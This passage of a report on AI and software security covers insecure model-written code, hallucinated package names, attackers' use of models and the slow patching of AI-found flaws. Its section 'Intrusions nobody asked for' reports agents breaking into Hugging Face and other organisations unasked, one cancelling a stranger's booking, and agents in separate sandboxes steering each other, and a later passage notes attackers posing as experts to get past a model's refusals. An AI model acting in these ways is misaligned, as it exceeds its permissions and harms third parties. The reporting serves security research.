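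The success rate was 34.3% where the danger was a memory error, 2.4% where it was server-side request forgery (an attacker making a server contact an address it should refuse), and 0.7% where it was revealing private information. A good programmer checks lengths as part of writing a copying routine. But the routine that sends a reply doesn't show which data the reply is allowed to contain, so the programmer has to think about who will use the program and how someone might abuse it.

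Wu and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that asked for secure code, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% but DeepSeek V4 Pro's by only 1.1 points. Scores for information leaks and forged requests stayed near the bottom. A general reminder helps a model apply checks it has already learned but doesn't supply the missing rule.

Every task came from a place where the existing code was vulnerable, so the original code would have scored zero, and these scores don't show that models are worse than people. Some agents reproduced that code from memory, including the flaw. The agents did no worse on security when they had to rewrite more of the project, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the largest tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a small gap leads the model to recreate the old flaw, which fits what Sun and colleagues found.

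Models also add flaws of their own. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes SecureAgentBench, a test with 105 tasks that require changes to several files. More than 20% of the working solutions contained vulnerabilities that the original code didn't have.

### Do newer models write safer code?

Language models do create unintended vulnerabilities, some more often than others. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek et al., 2026) tested 32 models from seven companies on 119 short tasks, with 100 answers per task. Each company's newest main model wrote code that was both working and secure more often than its oldest did. Even so, 13% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers and 28% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's worked but were insecure, and the other companies' newest main models fell in between. Google's share of working but insecure answers had barely changed since 2024 because its models had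 also become better at writing working code, from 69% of answers to 94%.

Almost every model copied incoming text into a log without removing line breaks, so an attacker could forge log entries. Other mistakes appeared as models became more sophisticated. In one task, earlier models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek searched for a user's text literally, while the newest ones interpreted it as a pattern. An attacker who supplies both the pattern and the text to be searched can make such a search use up the server's processing time.

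A library's design can affect security more than the choice of model. Some programs accept signed tokens as proof of identity and must verify the signatures. Among the models' working answers to this task, 73% were insecure in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to state which signing method to accept before it reads a token, so the models had to make the safe choice.

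### Compared with human programmers

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions with versions that three families of coding models wrote from the same descriptions. A scanner reported more flaws, and more severe ones, in the models' Python and Java code. In C, the models' code had fewer high-severity memory flaws than the human code, but this may be partly because the models' functions were only about half as long. The main comparison also used older models.

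The results from real projects are worse. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to let their work with coding agents be logged. A scanner reported about 3.8 times as many new flaws per line when an agent wrote practically all the code as when people wrote it themselves. But these developers were early adopters, and people who delegate everything may also check less or build different things. The scanner's warnings also aren't confirmed vulnerabilities.

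*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found a more favourable result in a census of 180 million repositories. Three agents each made the change just before a bug fix less often than their share of all changes would predict. Developers also reversed Claude Code's changes 32% less often than human ones. However, the census counted bugs of every kind, and a vulnerability may go unnoticed for years. Experiments with programmers are inconclusive because two earlier studies partly conflict, according to *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026).

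We therefore can't say whether models make more security mistakes per line than people would on the same work. Even if they make mistakes at the same rate, models can increase the total number of flaws because they make it easier to write more code.

Some of these flaws have appeared in public security advisories. Georgia Tech SSLab scanned 46,831 advisories published between May 2025 and 24 March 2026 and traced 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, 43 of them of high or critical severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports six such vulnerabilities in January, 15 in February and at least 35 in March. The rise could reflect wider use of coding agents, worse code, or both.

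The count misses many cases because developers often remove the traces that identify AI-written code. In The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, the project's Hanqing Zhao estimates that the real number is five to ten times higher, roughly 400 to 800. He points to OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories, only about 20 of them with clear signs of AI. The project also uses a language model to verify its cases and warns that its results may contain errors.

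### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Suppose the chat server's programmer asks an assistant how to shrink profile pictures, and it recommends a sensibly named package that doesn't exist. Normally the installation fails and she looks for another package. But anyone can register an unused name. If an attacker has registered that name and uploaded malicious code under it, the installation succeeds and the code runs on her machine.

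Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Spracklen and colleagues studied 2024 models and found that 5.2% of the packages commercial models mentioned had invented names, compared with 21.7% for open models. They collected 205,474 different invented names.

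In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The rates ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so leading open models seem to have improved greatly. The best commercial model in 2024 already had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models have hardly improved. None of the five was among the strongest models of late 2026, and none could look up names.

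Smaller open models still hallucinate packages often. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight open models, some of them very small. Retrieving relevant information before the models answered cut the rate to 11.5%. Checking that a package exists isn't enough, because an attacker may already have created it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small models running on users' own computers already belonged to poor-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI.

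Churilov found 2,282 invented names, and somebody registered 25 of them, about 1%, within roughly six months. If 4% of mentions are invented and 1% of those lead to a newly registered name, that is one mention in 2,500. Only one of the 25 is known to have carried malware, though he didn't inspect most of the others. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

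Slopsquatting is at most a new technique within a familiar family of attacks. Attackers have long registered misspelled versions of popular package names and waited for somebody to mistype one. The five models Churilov tested all produced the same 104 nonexistent package names, 54 of which were one character away from the name of a real package. Attackers can now also query a model beforehand to learn which mistakes it makes, and one registration may catch users of several models. The attack needs no flaw in the programmer's own code, and the registry and installer both work as designed, because the harm comes from trusting the model's suggestion.

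### Intrusions nobody asked for

An agent can also cause a security failure through its own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on security exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* reports that they also hacked other organisations and that, in a separate episode, some agents gained full control of a machine inside OpenAI. The agents used one zero-day and one Linux flaw that was already public. OpenAI had not asked for any of these intrusions.

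Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents involving six runs, according to Willison. Anthropic had wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Britain's AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 attempts at two exercises. Some targeted real people and organisations, but those attacks failed. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off safety filters, so its much higher rate doesn't show that its agents were more dangerous. Neither figure measures how often an ordinary coding assistant would do something similar.

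In at least one case from everyday use, quoted by Willison, an OpenClaw agent running Claude Opus 4.6 told its user that it had moved them up the waiting list for a gym class by cancelling another person's reservation. The agent exploited the same kind of flaw as the one in the chat server's room deletion, since the booking site didn't check who was cancelling. The quotation doesn't show exactly what the user had asked for.

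In all these cases the flaws and permissions already existed, and the publicly described ones are of familiar kinds. The agents combined them while pursuing goals other than causing harm, whereas the earlier examples of harmless parts forming a harmful whole needed an attacker who wanted to cause harm. Many of these agents had been set hacking exercises, though, so they had a reason to look for ways in.

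Agents can also combine badly. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who describes agents in separate sandboxes changing each other's behavior by leaving instructions through a shared service. As with McCullough's two machines, checking each sandbox alone would not reveal the problem.

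## What have attackers gained so far?

Language models have mainly let attackers work faster and more cheaply. Only one public case appears to involve criminals using a language model to find and exploit a zero-day, and that exploit may never have reached a victim. More often, attackers have used models to study already published flaws, or to search for leaked passwords and badly configured servers.

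Mixing different kinds of evidence makes it easy to overstate these gains. Attackers' use of a model is confirmed only if somebody observed it, for example because the company that runs the model could read their prompts. Exploit code that looks machine-written and a rise in attacks after better models appear are both consistent with such use, but they may have other explanations. Laboratory results, such as OpenAI's 948 Linux exploits, show only what attackers could do with the same tools.

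Some of those tools are widely available. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that the security company Forescout tested 50 models, including open and underground ones, and that half could write working exploits on their own. In Forescout's tests a year earlier, 93% of models failed to write exploits.

### A zero-day with an invented severity score

In May 2026 Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals who were working together on a mass attack. Their exploit, a Python script, bypassed two-factor login (which requires something besides a password) on a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Google didn't name the tool.

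The tool's developer had written a fixed exception into the login code, based on a mistaken assumption about what to trust. The chat server would have a similar flaw if it asked for a password and a code from the user's phone, but skipped the code for any request labelled as coming from the support desk. Someone with a stolen password would only have to add the label. The criminals also needed a valid username and password. The tool's flaw is a logic bug, so a fuzzer would have recorded a normal login. In this report's terms, it is a new instance of a known kind.

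The script's style led Google to suspect that the attacker had used a model. The code had a textbook layout, detailed help menus, and many explanatory notes like those in a programming lesson. It also gave the flaw a CVSS severity score that nobody had issued. A model trained on security advisories might well add such a score, which an attacker has little use for in his own tool.

Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the criminals both to discover the flaw and to exploit it. It doesn't believe they used Gemini, its own model, so it probably had no prompts to examine. The marks in the script are much better evidence about who wrote it than about who found the flaw. A person who noticed the exception while reading the code could have asked a chatbot to write the script, and it would have looked the same.

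Google also cites the type of flaw as evidence that a model helped discover it. It says leading models still struggle with large companies' complicated permission rules, but are increasingly able to notice when an exception contradicts what the developer intended. That makes a model's involvement plausible, though people find such flaws too. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) calls this the first confirmed case of its kind. That goes further than the evidence, which confirms the zero-day and shows that a model very probably wrote at least part of the exploit.

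The attack seems to have failed. Google told the tool's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. SiliconANGLE adds that the criminals' errors probably hindered the attack.

### What attackers asked models to do

Attackers' prompts are more direct evidence. Google Threat Intelligence Group observed APT45, a North Korean group, sending thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check whether exploits for them worked. Google thinks managing so many exploits would have been impractical for the group without AI. The group therefore gained a larger stock of n-day exploits.

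Other attackers were looking for unknown flaws. A group that Google calls UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a security expert and examine the software inside TP-Link routers. Pretending to be a professional is a common way to get around a model's refusals. The prompts show that the group tried to find flaws, but not that the model found any.

Some attackers also experimented with an add-on for Claude Code built from more than 85,000 vulnerability reports that the Chinese bug-bounty site WooYun collected between 2010 and 2016. This is close to a practical test of the recombination argument, because the attackers gave the model examples of old mistakes, hoping it would recognise them in other software. Google says such material can help a model notice logic flaws it would otherwise miss, but reports no zero-day from these experiments.

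Attackers have also used agents against real organisations. Google describes a suspected Chinese group that targeted a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform with two agent systems. One system recorded information about its targets and used it to choose the next scanning tool. The other looked for vulnerabilities and tried to verify them.

PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, uses a model during the attack itself. It sends Gemini a description of the screen, and Gemini replies with where to tap. This is clear evidence of AI in malware, but PROMPTSPY does it through Android's accessibility features, so it is not evidence of a model discovering a vulnerability.

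The best-documented case of AI agents using a zero-day against a real company is still the July intrusion at Hugging Face, which no criminal ordered.

### Exploitation in 2025 and 2026

Google has also counted how many flaws attackers exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that monthly CVE disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

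That percentage is a poor measure of how active attackers are. If researchers disclose twice as many flaws and attackers exploit the same number as before, the percentage halves. Attackers also had little time to exploit the flaws disclosed in August.

The number of exploited flaws did rise:

| | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 127 | 141 |
| Exploited flaws per month | 10.6 | 17.6 |
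| Zero-days per month | 8 | 11 |
| Remainder per month, mostly n-days | 2.6 | 6.6 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates High Risk | 28 | 75 |

The fourth row is calculated by subtraction, assuming that Google's total includes all the zero-days. On that assumption, exploited n-days rose about two and a half times and accounted for four of the seven additional flaws per month. Zero-days rose by a little over a third.

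Google says most of the growth came from n-days. N-days clearly grew at a faster rate, but zero-days and n-days each account for about half of the increase in absolute numbers. This split is based on Google's earlier review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), which counted 90 exploited zero-days in 2025, or 7.5 a month.

Eleven zero-days a month is about a third above the monthly average in 2023, the record year, when Google counted 100. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) nevertheless describes the rise as marginal. Zero-days still make up more than half of the exploited flaws in Google's data. Even so, most attacks could use old flaws, because criminals may use one n-day against thousands of companies, while a spy agency may save a zero-day for a few targets.

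The rise is concentrated in the flaws that Google rates High Risk. Without them, the count of exploited flaws is 99 in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, or about eight a month in both periods. But the ratings are Google's own, and they may exaggerate the change if Google tends to rate a flaw higher once attackers use it.

### How a patch reveals the flaw

Suppose the chat server's maintainers release a version that rejects names longer than 64 bytes. Even if their announcement is vague, anyone who compares the release with the previous version will see the new length check and can infer that the old version accepts longer names.

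Real updates are harder to read. One release may contain hundreds of changes, most of them unrelated to security. If the maker keeps the source code secret, the attacker has only the processor instructions, which can change when the maker recompiles the program even where its behaviour stays the same. Tools can match functions in the old version with those in the new one. Somebody then has to read the functions that differ, decide which change fixes a vulnerability, and work out whether outside input can reach it.

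Much of that work is careful reading, which a model can do quickly. It can explain what each change does, set aside the irrelevant ones and compare the rest with the maker's announcement. The attacker also has a good way to test inputs, because one that breaks the old version but not the new one probably uses the flaw that the patch fixed. As in variant analysis, starting from a patch avoids much of the guesswork that makes zero-days hard to find.

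Models used to be much better at reading patches than at writing exploits, as the Elastic researcher found with his Windows exploit in early 2026. The later Linux results suggest that stronger models have narrowed this gap, so attackers who can use them save time on both steps.

### Did AI cause the increase?

According to TechRadar, Google says only that "it is possible" attackers find it easier to use AI to compare versions and exploit n-days than to look for new zero-days. APT45's prompts show that at least one group uses models for related work, but not how many of the 141 exploited flaws involved a model.

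Another possible explanation is that attackers exploited more n-days using their old methods, because the doubling of disclosures gave them many more to choose from. AI may still have contributed indirectly, because researchers using models probably found some of the additional flaws. Google may also have become better at detecting attacks, or a few groups may have been more active than in 2025.

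Yearly totals can't show whether attackers' use of AI caused the increase. To show that, investigators would need to link individual exploits to models, for instance through prompts or files on a seized computer. It would also help to know whether exploits began to appear sooner after patches each time a stronger model came out.

### Exploited within four days

BeyondTrust sells software that technicians use to control other people's computers remotely. An AI research agent called Hacktron found that an outsider could run operating-system commands through two BeyondTrust products without logging in. The flaw is closely related to SQL injection, so it is another new instance of a known class.

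Help Net Security reports that one group of attackers exploited the flaw within four days of its public disclosure, and five more did so within a week. They gained higher privileges on the machines they entered, stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency on victims' computers.

In this case a model helped the attackers even if they didn't use one themselves. Hacktron did the difficult work of finding the flaw, and the disclosure then gave attackers a reason to study it. They may have used AI to write their exploits, but the speed of the attacks doesn't prove it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already warned in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had shrunk to days.

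Google's data suggest that AI-found flaws are often useful to attackers. Half of the flaws it identified as probably found by AI allow remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws Medium Risk and 39% Low Risk, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. That leaves about 3% of each group with higher ratings, so the AI-found flaws were apparently no more likely to be among the most dangerous.

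The difference may also have little to do with the models' abilities. Google says it largely reflects how researchers use AI, because they point agents at important infrastructure and code that guards sensitive privileges. A human team given the same targets would probably find fewer trivial flaws too.

AI software has itself given attackers more targets. Google tracked 2,076 vulnerabilities in AI-related programs over the twenty months, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Half of the 2026 disclosures affected frameworks for coordinating agents, such as Langflow and Flowise. These programs often hold access keys for other services, so breaking into one can give an attacker access to several of those services. Attackers are known to have exploited only a handful of the flaws so far, including one in LiteLLM that lets them take over the machine and steal such keys.

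### Britain's assessments

ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026) says that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks between September 2025 and August 2026. It helped with 337 of them and considered 80 nationally significant. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application or a remote-access service, a phishing message, or the misuse of a real account.

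techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that the agency's annual review, published on 3 November 2026, concluded that no AI use it had observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack. Even attackers linked to foreign states often relied on flaws whose patches the victims hadn't installed. This is good evidence that AI has not yet changed the general methods attackers use. It is much weaker evidence about whether AI has given them new vulnerabilities, because a zero-day buffer overflow found by a model would still belong to a familiar class of attack.

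The review's figures stop at the end of August. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers had started using agent frameworks that security testers built to probe networks with permission. The most prominent was ARTEX, which attackers reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses involved were new, and that such attacks had become cheaper because attackers could combine these frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold commercial ones.

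Many of these attacks don't need a software vulnerability. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists default and leaked passwords, weak programming interfaces and configuration mistakes as the main ways in. An agent can keep trying these at thousands of organisations for very little money. The magazine also reports that the company Infrawatch found such frameworks running on 8,105 computers. Some of those may belong to legitimate testers, so the count measures how available the frameworks are, not how many attacks have taken place.

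Alongside its review, the NCSC published a forecast to 2028, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which draws on classified intelligence as well as public sources. The classified material makes its judgements better informed than most, but outsiders can't check it. techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* says the agency expects that by 2028 states will be able to use AI in their cyber operations, and AI-powered malware will probably feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure. In June, RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reported the agency's view that attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028.

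NCSC New Zealand says more broadly that attackers increasingly use AI to discover vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. This is consistent with the prompts that Google saw, but the agency does not say how many vulnerabilities attackers have discovered this way.

In December the British agency's Peter Haigh warned of a further increase in what models can do, and argued in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (Haigh, 2026) that it changes the risk for every organisation. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the warning cited a model that had broken into a well-defended test network on every run. This laboratory result doesn't contradict the agency's finding that real attackers were still relying on familiar weaknesses.

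### What public data would miss

A zero-day is counted only after someone notices it, so a flaw that attackers used in August 2026 may not come to light until 2027, and the count for 2026 is likely to grow. Outsiders cannot count the exploits that attackers have built but not yet used.

The model's role is even easier to hide. Google can examine prompts sent to Gemini, but it can't see prompts sent to another company's model or to an open model on the attacker's own computer. Google Threat Intelligence Group also describes services that give attackers anonymous access to commercial models and keep opening new accounts for them. Attackers can delete the explanatory notes and invented scores from a script before using it, so investigators are most likely to recognise the work of those who don't bother.

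Help Net Security notes that CVE records have no standard label for flaws that AI found. Cloud companies also often fix such flaws in their own services without requesting a CVE. If criminals used a model to find a flaw in one company's website, both the flaw and the model's role in finding it might be missing from every public count.

Investigators can also overestimate AI's role. Many programmers now let a model write their routine code, and criminals presumably do the same. As this becomes more common, more exploits will have tidy help menus and textbook comments even when a person found the flaw and planned the attack.

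## What have defenders gained so far?

Defenders can now find flaws much faster, but fixing them still takes people weeks or months. In April 2026 Anthropic said maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos Preview had found. By 2 November, Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard listed 37,966 suspected flaws its models had found, of which maintainers had patched 629, or 1.7%. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers by then, and they had patched 12.4% of those.

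### From a finding to an installed update

Suppose a model finds the chat server's missing length check. Nobody is safer until people have done several more things:

1. The finder reproduces the flaw and reports it privately.
2. The maintainers check the report, look for duplicates and decide how urgent it is, which security teams call triage.
3. Somebody writes a patch, and the maintainers review and test it.
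4. The maintainers release a corrected version, and other projects that include the server's code release theirs.
5. Each owner of a chat server tests the new version and installs it.

Models have greatly sped up reproducing flaws and drafting patches. In October, OpenAI's agents wrote a patch for every Linux flaw they had exploited, according to Help Net Security. Models also help with preparation. Engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used one to set up a fuzzing lab in less than a day, which they estimate in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) would normally take at least several weeks.

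Work that depends on human judgement, such as validating and patching flaws, is still slow. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had hundreds of possible Linux crashes that nobody had yet validated. Maintainers typically acknowledged Anthropic's reports within about five hours, according to an analysis by the security company Tuskira in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026). But Anthropic's May 2026 update reports that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average can include only patched flaws, and most were still unpatched, so the typical delay is probably much longer.

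After the release, owners commonly need two to six weeks to test an ordinary package, and longer for cryptographic software or software built into devices. Tuskira estimates that three to five months pass between the private report and the installed fix. One flaw can also require many updates. For example, a mistake in ImageMagick, a widely used image-processing program, can end up in 18 or more other packages.

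### DARPA's test of finding and fixing

The AI Cyber Challenge was the first large test of whether systems built on language models could find and patch flaws without human help. DARPA, the American military's research agency, announced the results in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects, writing most of them by hand so that the models couldn't have seen them in training. Seven teams' systems then ran for about 143 hours, each with $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of model credits.

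Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The 68% is a share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA describes it as a share of those the systems identified. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

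The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, six in C programs and twelve in Java programs. CyberScoop reports that the systems patched eleven of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws.

DARPA gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but this is not the average cost of a patch. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a successful task could also be a demonstration that a flaw existed, an assessment of someone else's warning, or a correct grouping of these results. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 43 planted and 11 real flaws they patched. A single system might patch a flaw for less, because several teams often worked on the same one.

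Zhang and colleagues found that many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to detect. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 when they aimed it at the right parts of each program. Several teams lost points because their systems broke down. Two of the leading systems stopped working partway through, and another produced more than 1,200 inputs demonstrating the same flaw before it crashed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic methods would have finished in the top three.

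### Why somebody has to read the patch

Suppose a model fixes the chat server by rejecting names longer than 64 *characters*. The 80-byte name that caused the original crash was 80 English letters, so the server now rejects it and the test passes. But a Chinese character usually takes three bytes, so a name of 40 Chinese characters is 120 bytes long and still overflows the space. A different patch might reject names of exactly 64 bytes, which do fit, and prevent some users from keeping their names.

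Zhang and colleagues tested two simple patching agents on the 63 planted flaws, giving them an input that triggered each one. Both agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Each patch had to compile, stop the crash and pass the project's own tests, and two people then checked it by hand. Some patches passed every automatic test but were still wrong. Counting the best of three runs, one agent correctly patched 33 flaws and the other 31.

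Running the models for the whole experiment cost about $341, while checking the patches by hand took two person-weeks. Newer models would probably do better, but a passing test still wouldn't show that a patch works on inputs nobody has tried. Some teams in the challenge addressed this by briefly fuzzing the patched program or having a model review the change.

A correct security fix can still cause problems. Help Net Security notes that fixing a memory error can change a program's timing, and that a stricter check can reject data that other programs have always sent. Updating one package may also force an owner to update several others. The project's tests may miss these problems because they occur in somebody else's software.

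Open-source projects accepted 72 model-written security fixes from Google DeepMind's CodeMender in six months, according to Irregular's *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*. But Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, says patches suggested by AI tools often end up rewritten, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge*. Maintainers may rewrite a patch because it is wrong or because it doesn't suit the rest of the code, so the rewrites don't show how often the models make mistakes. The curl case described earlier, in which a suggested patch would have created a vulnerability, was one of 45 reports. It shows that the danger is real, but it is too little evidence to estimate a general failure rate.

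### Two ways to help maintainers

Project Glasswing began as Anthropic's programme to give selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's Glasswing page lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. The programme later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. In October Anthropic announced that members would move into "Specialized Access", one of three access levels in a wider scheme for security professionals.

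Partners mostly look for flaws in software they maintain. Anthropic separately scans open-source projects, and six outside security firms check some of the findings. The firms reproduce each of these flaws, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone to maintainers without this check. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. Since October, Anthropic has also let projects request a scan through its OSS-Scanner and sort the results themselves.

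OpenAI started Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits in June 2026. Maintainers first say what help they want, which may be testing or writing patches rather than more reports. Engineers review every finding before it reaches a maintainer, remove duplicates, correct the severity and prepare a patch in the form the project prefers. OpenAI says this review is essential because even the best models produce many false positives. The first participants, which included curl, Python and the Go programming language, also received free access to OpenAI's tools.

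By its launch, the programme had covered 19 projects and identified hundreds of security issues, and maintainers had accepted "dozens" of its patches. Those figures are too vague to calculate a patch rate, so we can't yet tell whether this approach leads to more fixes per report than Anthropic's. The approach does give maintainers less work per report.

### Reports are still outrunning patches

Anthropic's figures are more precise. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the dashboard's totals for 22 May, which make it possible to measure progress since then:

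| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without an outside check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Share of suspected flaws patched | 0.4% | 1.7% |

Up to May, Anthropic sent about 16 reports for every patch it knew of. Between May and November, it sent fewer than seven per patch, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch still almost tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

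In May, Anthropic attributed the low number of patches partly to how recent most reports were. Finders usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw. By November, every report from the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those first 1,596 reports, 967 would still have lacked a known fix, so recent reporting can no longer explain most of that backlog.

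Some of those reports will never lead to a patch, because they were duplicates or false alarms, or because the maintainers chose not to fix the flaw. Anthropic also misses some fixes that projects release without an announcement. Maintainers seem to have patched the worst flaws first. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic classed as high or critical severity (14%), but about 2% of the rest.

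Outsiders have found the data hard to interpret. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) thought there was "something fishy" about how few flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck reviewed the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. He counted only 217 fixed flaws, along with 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

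The ledger doesn't identify a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may be why Garrity's count is so much lower than Anthropic's 629. The duplicates are a more serious problem, because more than a fifth of the entries repeated another finding or one that somebody had already reported, and each may have taken up a maintainer's time. Anthropic's reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but a real flaw counted as confirmed even if the maintainers already knew about it.

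Companies have fixed flaws faster in their own code, where they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to accept each fix. Anthropic says customers of its Claude Security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. This is the vendor's own count, and it doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

### Linux after ten days

Ten days after OpenAI began its October search of Linux, maintainers had patched 61 of the 948 exploitable flaws. Another 43 had patches in staging, and people were reporting and publicly discussing 299 more. These 403 flaws were 43% of the total. The other 545 had not yet reached any of these stages.

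Some of this progress was probably other people's work. OpenAI thanked the wider security community for contributing findings, and NDTV's figure of 588 previously unknown flaws implies that somebody already knew about the other 360 or so. OpenAI's researchers also reviewed every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending it. They sent the most serious flaws first, as Linux developers had suggested.

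ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Torvalds as saying on 8 November that fixes were outpacing new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* explains that he was passing on a remark by Alexei Starovoitov, who maintains BPF, the part of Linux that lets users run small, checked programs inside the kernel. Torvalds thought most other parts of the kernel "haven't reached that point yet", an important limit that ITPro's quotation leaves out.

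Torvalds gave no counts, as Linux Stans' *Linux 7.4-rc2* points out, so nobody can tell how quickly BPF is catching up. If its developers had 100 reports waiting, fixed ten a week and received eight new ones, they would need 50 weeks to clear the backlog. BPF may also be unusual because one of its reviewers had already been using AI to check proposed changes, and flaws caught before release never become reports.

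AI has increased the amount of work going into Linux. The main two-week period for adding changes to version 7.4 brought in 19,671 of them, compared with about 15,000 normally. *Linux 7.4-rc1 Released With Nice Performance Improvements* (Larabel, 2026) reports that Torvalds attributes most of the increase to AI and welcomes that more of these fixes now arrive during normal development instead of in the weeks set aside for final testing. That is a gain for defenders, though the number of changes doesn't show how many fixed a vulnerability.

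### The people doing the fixing

Linux has hundreds of developers, but many important projects have very few. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a survey of 23 critical projects, 11 of which had only one or two maintainers. Maintainers often work unpaid. The maintainer of libxml2, which many operating systems and applications use to read structured data, stepped down in September 2025 after years of work for little income.

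Accurate reports can overwhelm maintainers as easily as false ones. The OpenSSL team used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now receives roughly 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). daily.dev's *Claude Code used to find remotely exploitable Linux kernel vulnerability* says reports to the Linux security list rose from two or three a week to five to ten a day. In May, Torvalds called the list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

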